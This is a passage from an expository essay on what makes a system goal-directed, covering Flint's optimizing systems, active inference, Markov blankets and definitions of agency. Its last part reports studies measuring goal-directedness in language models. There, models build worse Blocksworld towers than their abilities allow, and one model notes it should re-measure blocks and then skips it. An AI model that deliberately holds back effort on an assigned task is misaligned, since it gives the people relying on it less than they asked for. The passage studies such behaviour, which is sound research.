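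The last version is Nagel's own reply to a critic. He illustrates it with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The arms spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the arms. The relation between the engine's speed and the arms' position therefore depends on how the machine is built, not on the laws of nature alone.

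We can disconnect an engine's governor and leave the engine running, but the bowl that pushes a marble back also holds it up, so we can't remove one effect and keep the other. Requiring this kind of independence may exclude the marble, but it doesn't separate goal-directed systems from all the others that return to a resting state. We can also unhook the spring that closes a door, and the door then stays wherever we leave it, yet few people would say that a door with a spring is trying to shut.

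Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value. Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes a passage in which Nagel recalls that earlier physics treated even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

### A small target and a large basin

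Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, counts the marble as an *optimizing system* and treats the difference as one of degree. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it along the way. A configuration is an arrangement of everything in the system, including whatever moves it towards the target. One example is a sealed chamber containing builders, materials and a plan for a house. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

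Another example is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If each adjustment is 0.05 times the slope, then

new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2).

The program's guesses go from 1 to 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If we overwrite the guess with 2 while the program is running, the next guess is 1.2 and the program recovers. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. But Flint is wrong to say that any starting guess will work, because a guess of −1 leads to −1.41 instead of 1.41.

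Flint classifies several other systems:

| System | Optimizing system? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It rolls back after a push, but a barrier can stop it |
| The same ball with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Yes, more strongly | The robot can lift the ball over the barrier |
| Tree | Yes | It keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch |
| Satellite | No | A push puts it in a new orbit, and it doesn't return to the old one |
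| Moving billiard balls | No | If we move one ball, the balls stop in different places |
| Bottle of water with a cap | No | A water molecule that we put outside doesn't go back in |

Whether the billiard table counts as an optimizing system under Flint's definition depends on the choice of target. Flint considers where the balls stop, but we could instead choose all the configurations in which no ball is moving. This set is tiny compared with all the ways the balls could be moving, and friction brings them to it however we disturb them, so the table would then be an optimizing system. Measures like MEG also depend on someone choosing the right target variables.

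Flint compares optimizing systems by their robustness and retargetability, which help distinguish the ball from the robot. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley, but no comparable change to the valley would send the ball there. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since another tiny change could disable the robot.

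Flint gives a tree as an example of an optimizing system that isn't a goal-directed agent. In a review published with the essay, the reviewer objects that Flint never explains the difference. The reviewer proposes that agents differ by learning, which lets them reach their goals in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one they are in. By this standard, bacteria that spread an infection may be optimizing without being agents.

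### Measuring optimisation in bits

Flint contrasts this definition with an earlier one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, who looks at how unlikely a good result would have been by chance. We rank the possible outcomes by an agent's preferences and calculate

optimisation = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

Suppose a mouse passes through ten junctions in a maze, turning left or right at each, and only one of the 1,024 possible ends has cheese. If the mouse finds the cheese, it scores 10 bits, because only 1 in 1,024 outcomes is at least that good. If four ends had cheese, finding any of them would score 8 bits. The score rises by one bit each time the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached is halved.

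A mouse that tosses a coin at every junction finds the cheese in about one run in 1,024, and it too scores 10 bits for that run. We could repeat the runs to rule out luck, or use Flint's approach, which is to move the mouse and see whether it still reaches the cheese.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan also pointed out that some definitions of optimisation would make a bottle cap an optimiser. If ten water molecules are each as likely to be outside the bottle as inside, and we rank outcomes by how many are inside, a cap that keeps them all in scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Flint's definition excludes the cap because it doesn't bring back a molecule that has got out. But Yudkowsky's measure has the advantage of giving partial credit for a fairly good outcome, whereas Flint's definition considers only whether the system is in the target set.

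### Goals and mistakes

Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads five degrees too low, so the thermostat keeps the room at twenty-five degrees instead of twenty. It is as persistent as before. If persistence determines its goal, its goal is now twenty-five degrees, and we can't say that it is making the room too warm by mistake.

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) makes the possibility of mistakes central to goal-directedness. A goal-directed action can start too late, stop too early or respond to the wrong thing. In *Biological Mistakes*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues contrast organisms with atoms and inorganic molecules, which follow physical laws and can't make mistakes. Presumably the marble can't either.

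Organisms make mistakes partly because they respond to signs of things instead of the things themselves. Blood, for example, clots to prevent dangerous bleeding, but it cannot detect an injury directly. Platelets, the cell fragments that help form clots, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injuries expose. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a *marker*. If platelets meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery, they may form a clot where there is no injury and block the artery.

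Organisms also use markers to determine when to stop. Food can take hours to nourish the body's tissues, so an animal that kept eating until then would eat far too much. Animals stop sooner, partly because their stomachs have stretched.

This explains how a system can pursue something it doesn't represent. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. It also helps with the mouse that followed a sprayed smell to an empty arm and scored 0 under MEG. Hill and colleagues can say that this mouse is pursuing cheese and has made a mistake.

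A possible objection comes from autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own cells. Matthen and Levy argued in 1984 that Nagel would have to call this destruction the immune system's goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, and that the immune system has mistaken a marker on the body's cells for a marker of infection. But they take it as agreed that organisms have survival goals, so their account helps us recognise mistakes without explaining what gives an organism its goals.

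### Testing for a stored goal

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes using interventions to test whether a system only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable. We could try such a test on Flint's robot by changing its memory of where the ball should go, then pushing the ball away from the new destination. If the robot keeps bringing the ball back there, the memory we changed helps determine the robot's goal.

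It may be hard to know what to change. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, but the classifiers may have been unable to detect them there. Since the weights determine everything such a network does, they must contain any information about its task that its responses reveal.

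### One target, many steps

Many steps can belong to the pursuit of one goal because they are all part of how the system reaches the same target set. An oak can replace a lost branch without having a subgoal of replacing it, and the robot in the corridor can fetch the key on its way to the exit without representing "fetch the key" as a separate step. A mouse that hides from a noise and then heads for the cheese again still has the same goal if it tended towards the cheese throughout.

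This makes unity easy to achieve, perhaps too easy. If a woman is repairing a boat and learning Greek, the situations in which she has done both form a small set that she tends towards. The definition then lets us treat two unrelated projects as one goal, as trees and programs did. Barandiaran and Rama give the goal more structure in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, where they describe errors as failures of coordination within or between branches of goals. Their example is the infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place and still reaches there after seeing someone hide it elsewhere.

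Some intermediate steps may also need a representation. A bird can't find out whether its chicks will survive in a nest until the nest is finished, so their survival can't guide the building. Hill and colleagues argue that a bird that corrects faults in its nest must therefore compare the nest with an internal standard. But researchers have also considered whether birds could build complex nests by following simple rules, such as responding to the nest's current state. No experiment has yet tested for the standard that Hill and colleagues predict.

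The evidence is better for birdsong. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating their fathers and practising thousands of times. In 2022, Duffy and colleagues found that a young bird's dopamine neurons were more active when its attempt was closer to its father's song, even without external reward. To make this comparison, the bird's brain must have stored something about how the song should sound.

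## Active inference and the boundary of the agent

In *active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, an agent has a probability distribution over the observations it expects, with high probabilities for the ones it likes. It pursues every goal by acting to make its observations match this distribution. A young zebra finch does roughly the same when it practises until its song resembles a stored version of its father's.

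Active inference applies Friston's *free energy principle*, according to which living things maintain themselves by minimising free energy. Free energy is, roughly, an upper bound on how surprising an agent's observations are. The agent can reduce it by correcting its model of the world or by changing the world to fit the model.

### Risk and ambiguity

To choose an action, the agent calculates the *expected free energy* of each one and favours the lowest. For an action a, it is

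G(a) = D[Q(o | a) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(s | a) H[P(o | s)].

The first term, the *risk*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the distribution of observations the agent predicts if it takes action a, Q(o | a), and the distribution it prefers, C(o). The second term, the *ambiguity*, measures how uncertain the observations would still be if the agent knew the state s. The sum averages H, the entropy of the observations in a given state, over the states the action may lead to.

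Suppose a mouse can look for cheese in a bright arm of a maze or a dark one. It believes there is cheese in the bright arm with probability 0.7 and in the dark arm with probability 0.9. It always sees correctly whether there is cheese in the bright arm, but it is right only 80% of the time in the dark arm. Its preferred distribution assigns probability 0.9 to seeing cheese and 0.1 to seeing none.

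In the bright arm, the mouse expects to see cheese with probability 0.7, so the risk is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.15.

In the dark arm, the agent expects to see cheese with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is slightly closer to what it prefers. But its observations there are unreliable, with an ambiguity of −0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.50.

| | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
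|---|---|---|---|
| Bright arm | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Dark arm | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The mouse therefore favours the bright arm, although the dark arm is more likely to have cheese. As in *Normative active inference* (2025), we can turn these totals into probabilities. We use MEG's exponential formula, with −G in place of expected utility. The mouse chooses the bright arm with probability 0.61 when β is 1 and 0.90 when β is 5.

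If the agent could always observe the state directly, only the risk would remain. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes ambiguity as the extra term for problems where part of the state is hidden. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) also subtracts a term for novelty, which is what the agent expects to learn about how states produce observations.

The same paper allows preferences over states instead of observations. A mouse that only prefers to see cheese would be just as satisfied with a convincing wax copy, whereas a mouse with preferences over states would want the cheese to be there. With preferences over states, the dark arm in our example would have no risk, because its 90% chance of cheese is exactly what the mouse prefers. The mouse would still favour the bright arm, by 0.15 to 0.50.

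Matching a distribution is different from maximising a reward or a utility. If the mouse's preferred probability of seeing cheese is 0.9, an action that always shows it cheese has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while an action that shows it cheese 90% of the time has a risk of 0. With equal ambiguity, the mouse would prefer the second action. To model a mouse that wants cheese as often as possible, we have to make its preference more extreme. With a preferred probability of 0.999, the first action has a risk of 0.001 and the second has a risk of 0.37.

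Reducing ambiguity can also make an agent look as if it has a goal that it lacks. In the food-seeking task in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the agent can see exactly how much food a source holds only when it is at that source. Reducing ambiguity therefore draws it to food even without any preference for food. Someone who watched only its movements could easily conclude that it had such a preference.

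### Whether a desire is a kind of belief

Both C and Q are probability distributions, so the theory seems to turn desires into beliefs about the future. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) mention critics who doubt that it can preserve the ordinary distinction between beliefs and desires. The distinction matters because the two should respond differently to evidence. If the mouse finds the bright arm empty for a week, it should become less confident that cheese is there, but it has no reason to want cheese less. If wanting cheese were only expecting to see it, a week without finding any would be a reason to stop wanting it.

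A defender can reply that preferences have their own term in the formula. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021), for example, simulates an agent called Bob whose preferences are a separate list of numbers. Suppose our mouse learns that the bright arm has cheese only 30% of the time. Q changes and C stays the same, so the risk of the bright arm rises from 0.15 to 1.03. The mouse now favours the dark arm, at 0.60, but still wants cheese as much as before.

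This answers the objection for expected free energy, but it also makes the original claim less surprising. C has the form of a probability distribution, but the mouse doesn't use it to predict what it will see, and seeing an empty arm doesn't change it, so it functions as a desire.

Other parts of the theory separate the two less clearly. Bruineberg and colleagues explain that active inference treats a command to move as a prediction of how the body will feel, and that movement reduces the error in this prediction. To raise an arm, a person predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and the arm moves until the prediction is true. The prediction is false at first and the person has to keep it anyway, as we would expect of an intention but not of a belief. Indifference is also awkward to represent. In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022), having no preference about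 something amounts to liking whatever the agent predicts. This is convenient because it sets the risk to 0, but a mouse that doesn't care what colour the walls are doesn't really like the colour it expects.

Bob's preferences are stored in his program, so he represents his goal. The free energy principle covers far more than such programs. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), the systems the principle describes will "look as if" they are minimising risk and resolving ambiguity. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains the phrase as a mathematical equivalence, meaning that at a suitable scale we can describe a brain's activity exactly by treating it as inference. He compares this to an astronomer who treats the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. This description loses nothing needed to predict the moon's orbit, but someone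 who wanted to land there would need to know about the craters.

Such an equivalence is enough for an instrumentalist, but a realist would still ask which part of the brain plays the role of C. Describing a system as observing and acting also requires first saying where it ends and its surroundings begin. Friston draws this boundary by defining an observer as something that has a Markov blanket.

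### Markov blankets

Judea Pearl introduced *Markov blankets* in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with causal diagrams. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that makes the rest of the diagram irrelevant to it. The blanket contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat may cause movement in the house, which sets off the alarm. A power surge can also set it off. John, a neighbour, phones when he hears the alarm, and sometimes when his tinnitus makes him think he hears it. The blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. Once we know about both, learning of a burglar doesn't further help us predict whether John will phone. The blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm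 and the power surge. The surge belongs there because, when the alarm is ringing, ruling out a surge makes movement more likely.

Friston's 2013 paper "Life as we know it" gave blankets a much larger role. In its simulation, particles move in a fluid, affect their neighbours and eventually form a blob. Friston picked out the eight most closely connected particles as the *internal* states and traced their blanket. He then divided the blanket into *sensory* states, which the outside affects directly, and *active* states, the rest. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Later writers concluded that a Markov blanket marks the real boundary of a cell, an animal or a mind.

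Bruineberg and colleagues object that treating the blanket as a physical boundary mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. A map shows both rivers and contour lines, but only the rivers exist in the landscape. The critics call the original statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket", and argue that the success of the first is no evidence for the second. The ring of particles in the simulation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Particles affect only those close to them, so the ones that shield the internal particles were bound to be nearby. The diagram left out some of the simulation's forces, and the choice of eight internal particles seems to have been mostly arbitrary.

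Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both directly cause nerve cells in the patient's spine to fire, and because they share this effect, the blanket of the brain's command includes the hammer. If the blanket were the patient's boundary, the hammer would be part of it. We could count the spinal cells as internal instead, but the hammer would still be in the blanket because it makes them fire. A passer-by's kick that moved the leg directly would then be in the blanket too, because the kick and the spinal cells would both be causes of the movement.

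One could answer that the diagram is too crude, since the hammer strikes a tendon, which then affects the nerve cells. If we add the tendon, it takes the hammer's place in the blanket. But then the boundary has moved because we redrew the diagram, not because the patient or the hammer changed. We could keep adding causes closer to the brain, and the right place to stop depends on what we want the diagram for.

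Defenders have tried to pick out the right blankets by counting only those around systems that minimise free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this includes too much, because researchers have described the Watt governor, the Earth's climate and reactions between enzymes in the same terms. A defender could accept that governors have minds, or could argue for one particular diagram on other grounds, in which case those grounds would mostly determine where the boundary is drawn.

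Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) think the contrast is too sharp. Their commentary, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, proposes a continuum between blankets as useful tools and blankets as real boundaries. That seems right for a cell, because we can find its membrane without any diagram, and the blanket in a good model may well coincide with that membrane. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, is more pessimistic, arguing that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head.

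### Norms of the system's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue in *Defining Agency* that making an agent's boundary depend on a modeller leads to a regress. If an agent needs an observer to separate it from its surroundings, the observer is presumably an agent too and needs another observer, and so on. They therefore require an agent to draw its own boundary. A living cell does so, because its chemical reactions keep rebuilding the membrane that holds them together.

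This is the first of their three conditions, *individuality*. The second, *interactional asymmetry*, is that the system is the active source of what it does. The third, *normativity*, is that it regulates what it does according to its own norms, and so can succeed or fail by them.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
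| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the examples in this table, only the bacterium is acting as an agent. The conditions apply to a particular interaction, so the kitten and the person with tremors may well be agents at other times.

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. Barandiaran and colleagues define it as *modulation*, which means that the agent can sometimes change the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. A person diving off a cliff did this by jumping, and a gliding bird does it by tilting its wings. This definition doesn't make soaring flight passive, which is what Rosenblueth and colleagues had to call it. Requiring the agent to supply the energy would fit the bird poorly, because it gets most of its energy from the wind. We could also look for statistical signs that the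 agent influences its surroundings more than they influence it, but for most of the way down, the diver looks much like a person falling.

The norms come from the agent's need to keep itself going. Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as a network of processes that would run down if separated. Each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other. The agent modulates how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of these processes. For the bacterium, swimming towards food is a success because it keeps the network running.

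This excludes many of the systems in earlier sections. A thermostat doesn't fall apart if the room gets cold, and we choose its setting. Barandiaran and colleagues also say we shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function someone else has fixed. The Atari program DQN would therefore not qualify, although Butlin counts it as an agent.

People also pursue goals that do nothing for their survival, as when a smoker crosses town for cigarettes. The definition can allow for this because the processes needn't be biological. They may include habits, and smoking maintains the habit of smoking. But a person may give up her life for a stranger, and it is hard to find a process in her that this maintains. The account is more convincing about where an agent's first goals come from than about all the goals it can have later.

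It also still depends partly on the modeller's choices. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that whether something counts as modulation or as ordinary mutual influence often depends on how the modeller sets up the equations.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a version of the same definition and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They split the third condition in two, so that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. These four choices make up a *reference frame*.

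The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, when the agent is a program, we could include its whole neural network and random number generator in the agent, or only the last few layers of the network. Some standard quantities, such as the best policy, can change with this choice.

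For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' method, which may find an agent when a system is described with one set of causal variables but not when it is described with another.

For goals, they point to the familiar problem that any system can be described as pursuing one. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of usefulness.

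Whether a policy is adaptive depends on what we count as a change in behaviour. The mouse's policy of turning towards the smell of cheese is adaptive if any difference in output is enough, but not if the policy itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument. They haven't yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their claim formally, and they leave open how to choose a good frame.

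The four cases differ in strength. With the stick, we may just be asking about two different systems, and a person with a stick can unsurprisingly do things that a person without one can't. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone. But the adaptation case is open to a similar reply. In every frame, the policy's output varies with its input and its rule stays the same. The two frames differ only in which of these facts is called "adaptive". The goals case is the strongest, because there we use the further principle to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour.

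### Relative or subjective

Even if Abel and colleagues are right, goals need not exist only in the eye of the beholder, which is where Rajcic and Søgaard placed measures of goal-directedness. A property can be relative without being subjective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, whether or not anyone is watching.

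Goal-directedness can depend on what the analyst chooses to measure or include. A mouse's MEG score depends on the target variable, and Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only if its designers are included in the analysis. Two people can therefore reach different conclusions about the thermostat without disagreeing, as long as each says what they included.

If goals depended on what some observer thought, we would have to ask what made that observer an agent. This regress is much less of a problem if goals are relative to a frame, because a frame is a set of choices that we can write down, and it doesn't need an observer.

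The comparison with velocity fails in two ways, however. First, physics converts a velocity between frames by adding the speed of the train, but we have no general rule for converting a mouse's score for cheese into its score for position, and we could hardly have one before someone defines the frames exactly. Second, the track is no better a frame for velocity than the train, but some frames for goals are clearly worse than others. For example, describing the broken thermostat as wanting 20 degrees lets us predict nothing beyond "its output is always 20 degrees".

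Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If that works, the choice isn't arbitrary, at least for someone who wants to predict the system. Two people may still pick different frames because they want to know different things, such as a vet who asks whether the mouse is hungry and an engineer who asks whether it will turn left. Once each has chosen the variables and the goals to compare, moving the cheese will show them which goals fit, regardless of what they hoped to find.

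## Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A researcher can state a language model's goal in the prompt, so there is less need to infer the goal than with a mouse. But if the model does badly, it may have lacked either the ability or the effort. MEG doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, a mouse with a poor sense of smell gets a low score for seeking cheese however hard it tries.

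In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random).

Here "actual" is the agent's average performance, "random" is the average performance of an agent that picks actions at random, and "full use" is how well the agent would do if it used all its relevant capabilities. An agent that uses all of them scores 1, even if it performs poorly, and an agent that does no better than chance scores 0.

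Suppose a model has to build the highest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 7 centimetres high. It doesn't know the heights, but it can measure each block as often as it likes. As in the real experiments, the measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Assume for simplicity that the model already knows which block is tallest. If it measures the other two once each, it will get their order wrong about 17% of the time, and its towers will average 0.83 × 18 + 0.17 × 17 = 17.83 centimetres. If it averages four measurements of each, it will get the order wrong 3% of the time, and its towers will average 17.97 centimetres. Towers made from two blocks picked at random average 16.67 centimetres.

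If a separate test shows that the model takes four measurements when finding a block's height is its whole task, but it takes only one when it builds a tower, then

GD = (17.83 − 16.67) / (17.97 − 16.67) ≈ 0.89.

The model skipped three quarters of the measurements but lost little height, so its score is still high.

A second model might take one measurement in both cases. It would build equally good towers but score 1, because the separate test would put its full ability at 17.83. That score is right if the model can't average measurements, but too high if it can but doesn't. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones, so that a model is more likely to show its full ability on the short ones.

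### Building with blocks

They used four tasks in Blocksworld, a simulated world of blocks that the model controls by typing commands:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest tower it can from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
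| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, and building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, divide them and build the towers | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, the simulation replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added a distracting passage from Wikipedia to 20% of its replies. The researchers estimated full use by running 10,000 simulations of an agent that made the same errors the model had made in the separate tests.

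The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these are now old. They also tried reasoning models, but these were hard to evaluate because they often made up the simulation's replies.

Several models scored about 1 on cognitive effort, but most scored below 1 on information gathering and the combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so.

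Taking fewer measurements can be reasonable, because a block that is clearly too short needs only one. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two once each, and it built the best possible tower. The score depends only on the tower's height, so models aren't penalized for skipping unnecessary measurements. Most models still built shorter towers than their measuring ability predicted.

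The goal-directedness scores also differed from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a given pair of towers almost perfectly in the separate test, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores were lower.

Models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, which might explain the shortfall. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, even though the conversation was at least as long. They may have benefited from being told what to do next, but the records show that models nearly always knew which steps the task required.

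Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better at information gathering when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level predicted from its abilities.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But every test involved stacking or measuring blocks, and they say that establishing such a property would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings.

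A model with a low score may still have goals. If developers trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, it may stop measuring to pursue that goal instead. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model whose goal had drifted would also get a low score.

Newer models may behave differently. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, in another version of Blocksworld. It solved 60% to 80% of the solvable problems and identified all the unsolvable ones. But we can't tell from a success rate whether o3 failed at the rest because it lacked the ability or because it didn't fully use it.

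### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and internal representations of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid as text, with letters marking its own position and the goal, and chose one move at a time. The researchers counted a move as correct if it was on a shortest route to the goal.

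In one set of tests, the share of correct moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. The share was 100% on grids without obstacles and 66.6% in full mazes. But mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference in 300 pairs of grids. This suggests the model wasn't just following a fixed rule such as "go right", which would have worked on some grids and failed on their mirror images.

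Other grids had a locked door between the model and the goal. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in 100% of runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, and the model was in the same position as the corridor robot after the passer-by let it through. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In a third kind of grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would take each route about half the time.

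Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door, even though some grids had no door. Repeating the runs without that explanation would help to separate the two possible causes. The model usually left the key alone when there was no door, as we would expect if it normally fetched the key to get through the door.

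The model did much worse when part of the grid was hidden. It revisited areas and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and so did the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking. Arghal and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a lack of ability or of goal-directedness, so they kept to grids the model could see in full.

### Reading a map from the activations

An agent can also make wrong moves because it is mistaken about where things are. The mouse that followed a sprayed smell to an empty arm was trying to get cheese, but it scored 0 on MEG. To find out how GPT-OSS-20B represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues examined its *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from the activations.

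One probe predicted from the activations and a cell's coordinates whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Its accuracy was about 70% overall and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. The first probe identified the goal's cell correctly 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the actual goal. Another probe estimated the number of steps remaining to the goal, with an average error of about three steps.

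The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

However, the decoded map also makes some correct moves look wrong. On 15-by-15 grids, 21.3% of the model's moves were wrong on the true grid, and 60.1% of these (12.8% of all moves) were right on the decoded map. But 21.5% of moves were wrong on the decoded map, and 61.1% of these (13.1% of all moves) were right on the true grid. So when the two maps disagreed about a move, the decoded map was no better a guide to what the model did. On 7-by-7 grids, 1.3% of all moves were right only on the decoded map and 8.6% were right only on the true grid, so the true grid was a much better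 guide.

Arghal and colleagues think this happened partly because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the goal and one for the agent. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the true grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes almost any move more likely to count as correct. The decoded map also contains errors from both the model and the probe, which the experiment can't fully separate.

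Even a perfect map would show only the model's representation of where the goal square is. A model that had to avoid that square, or count the walls around it, might represent its position equally well. To test whether the activations represent the square as a goal, we could change the instruction, keep the grid the same and see what changes in the activations.

### Reading a plan

A different probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a sensible route from its own earlier guesses. The best probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations recorded before the model began to reason, and 66.5% of the time using activations recorded after the reasoning. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

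The earlier activations were more useful for predicting longer sequences. From them, the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. The probe's accuracy on the map also fell, from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that as the model reasons, its activations come to represent less of the grid and the route and more of the next move.

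Random guessing is a weak baseline for predicting a plan, though, because moves in a grid tend to repeat. If 60% of moves were in the same direction as the one before, a probe with information about only the first move that predicted the rest would repeat it would get five moves in a row right about 5% of the time (0.415 × 0.6⁴). The results for the next move are therefore more convincing than those for long plans.

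A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used it, the researchers moved the agent or the goal to a new position, recorded the resulting activations and copied some of them into a run on the original grid. If the copied activations controlled the model's choice, the move should have changed to suit the new position. Copying from a single layer of the network never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying from all layers at once did change it when the copied activations were those for the grid itself or those just before the answer. But replacing everything the network has computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid. The experiment therefore shows that the model's move depends on this information, but it doesn't identify a particular part of the network that stores the goal.

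### Training on one word or all of them

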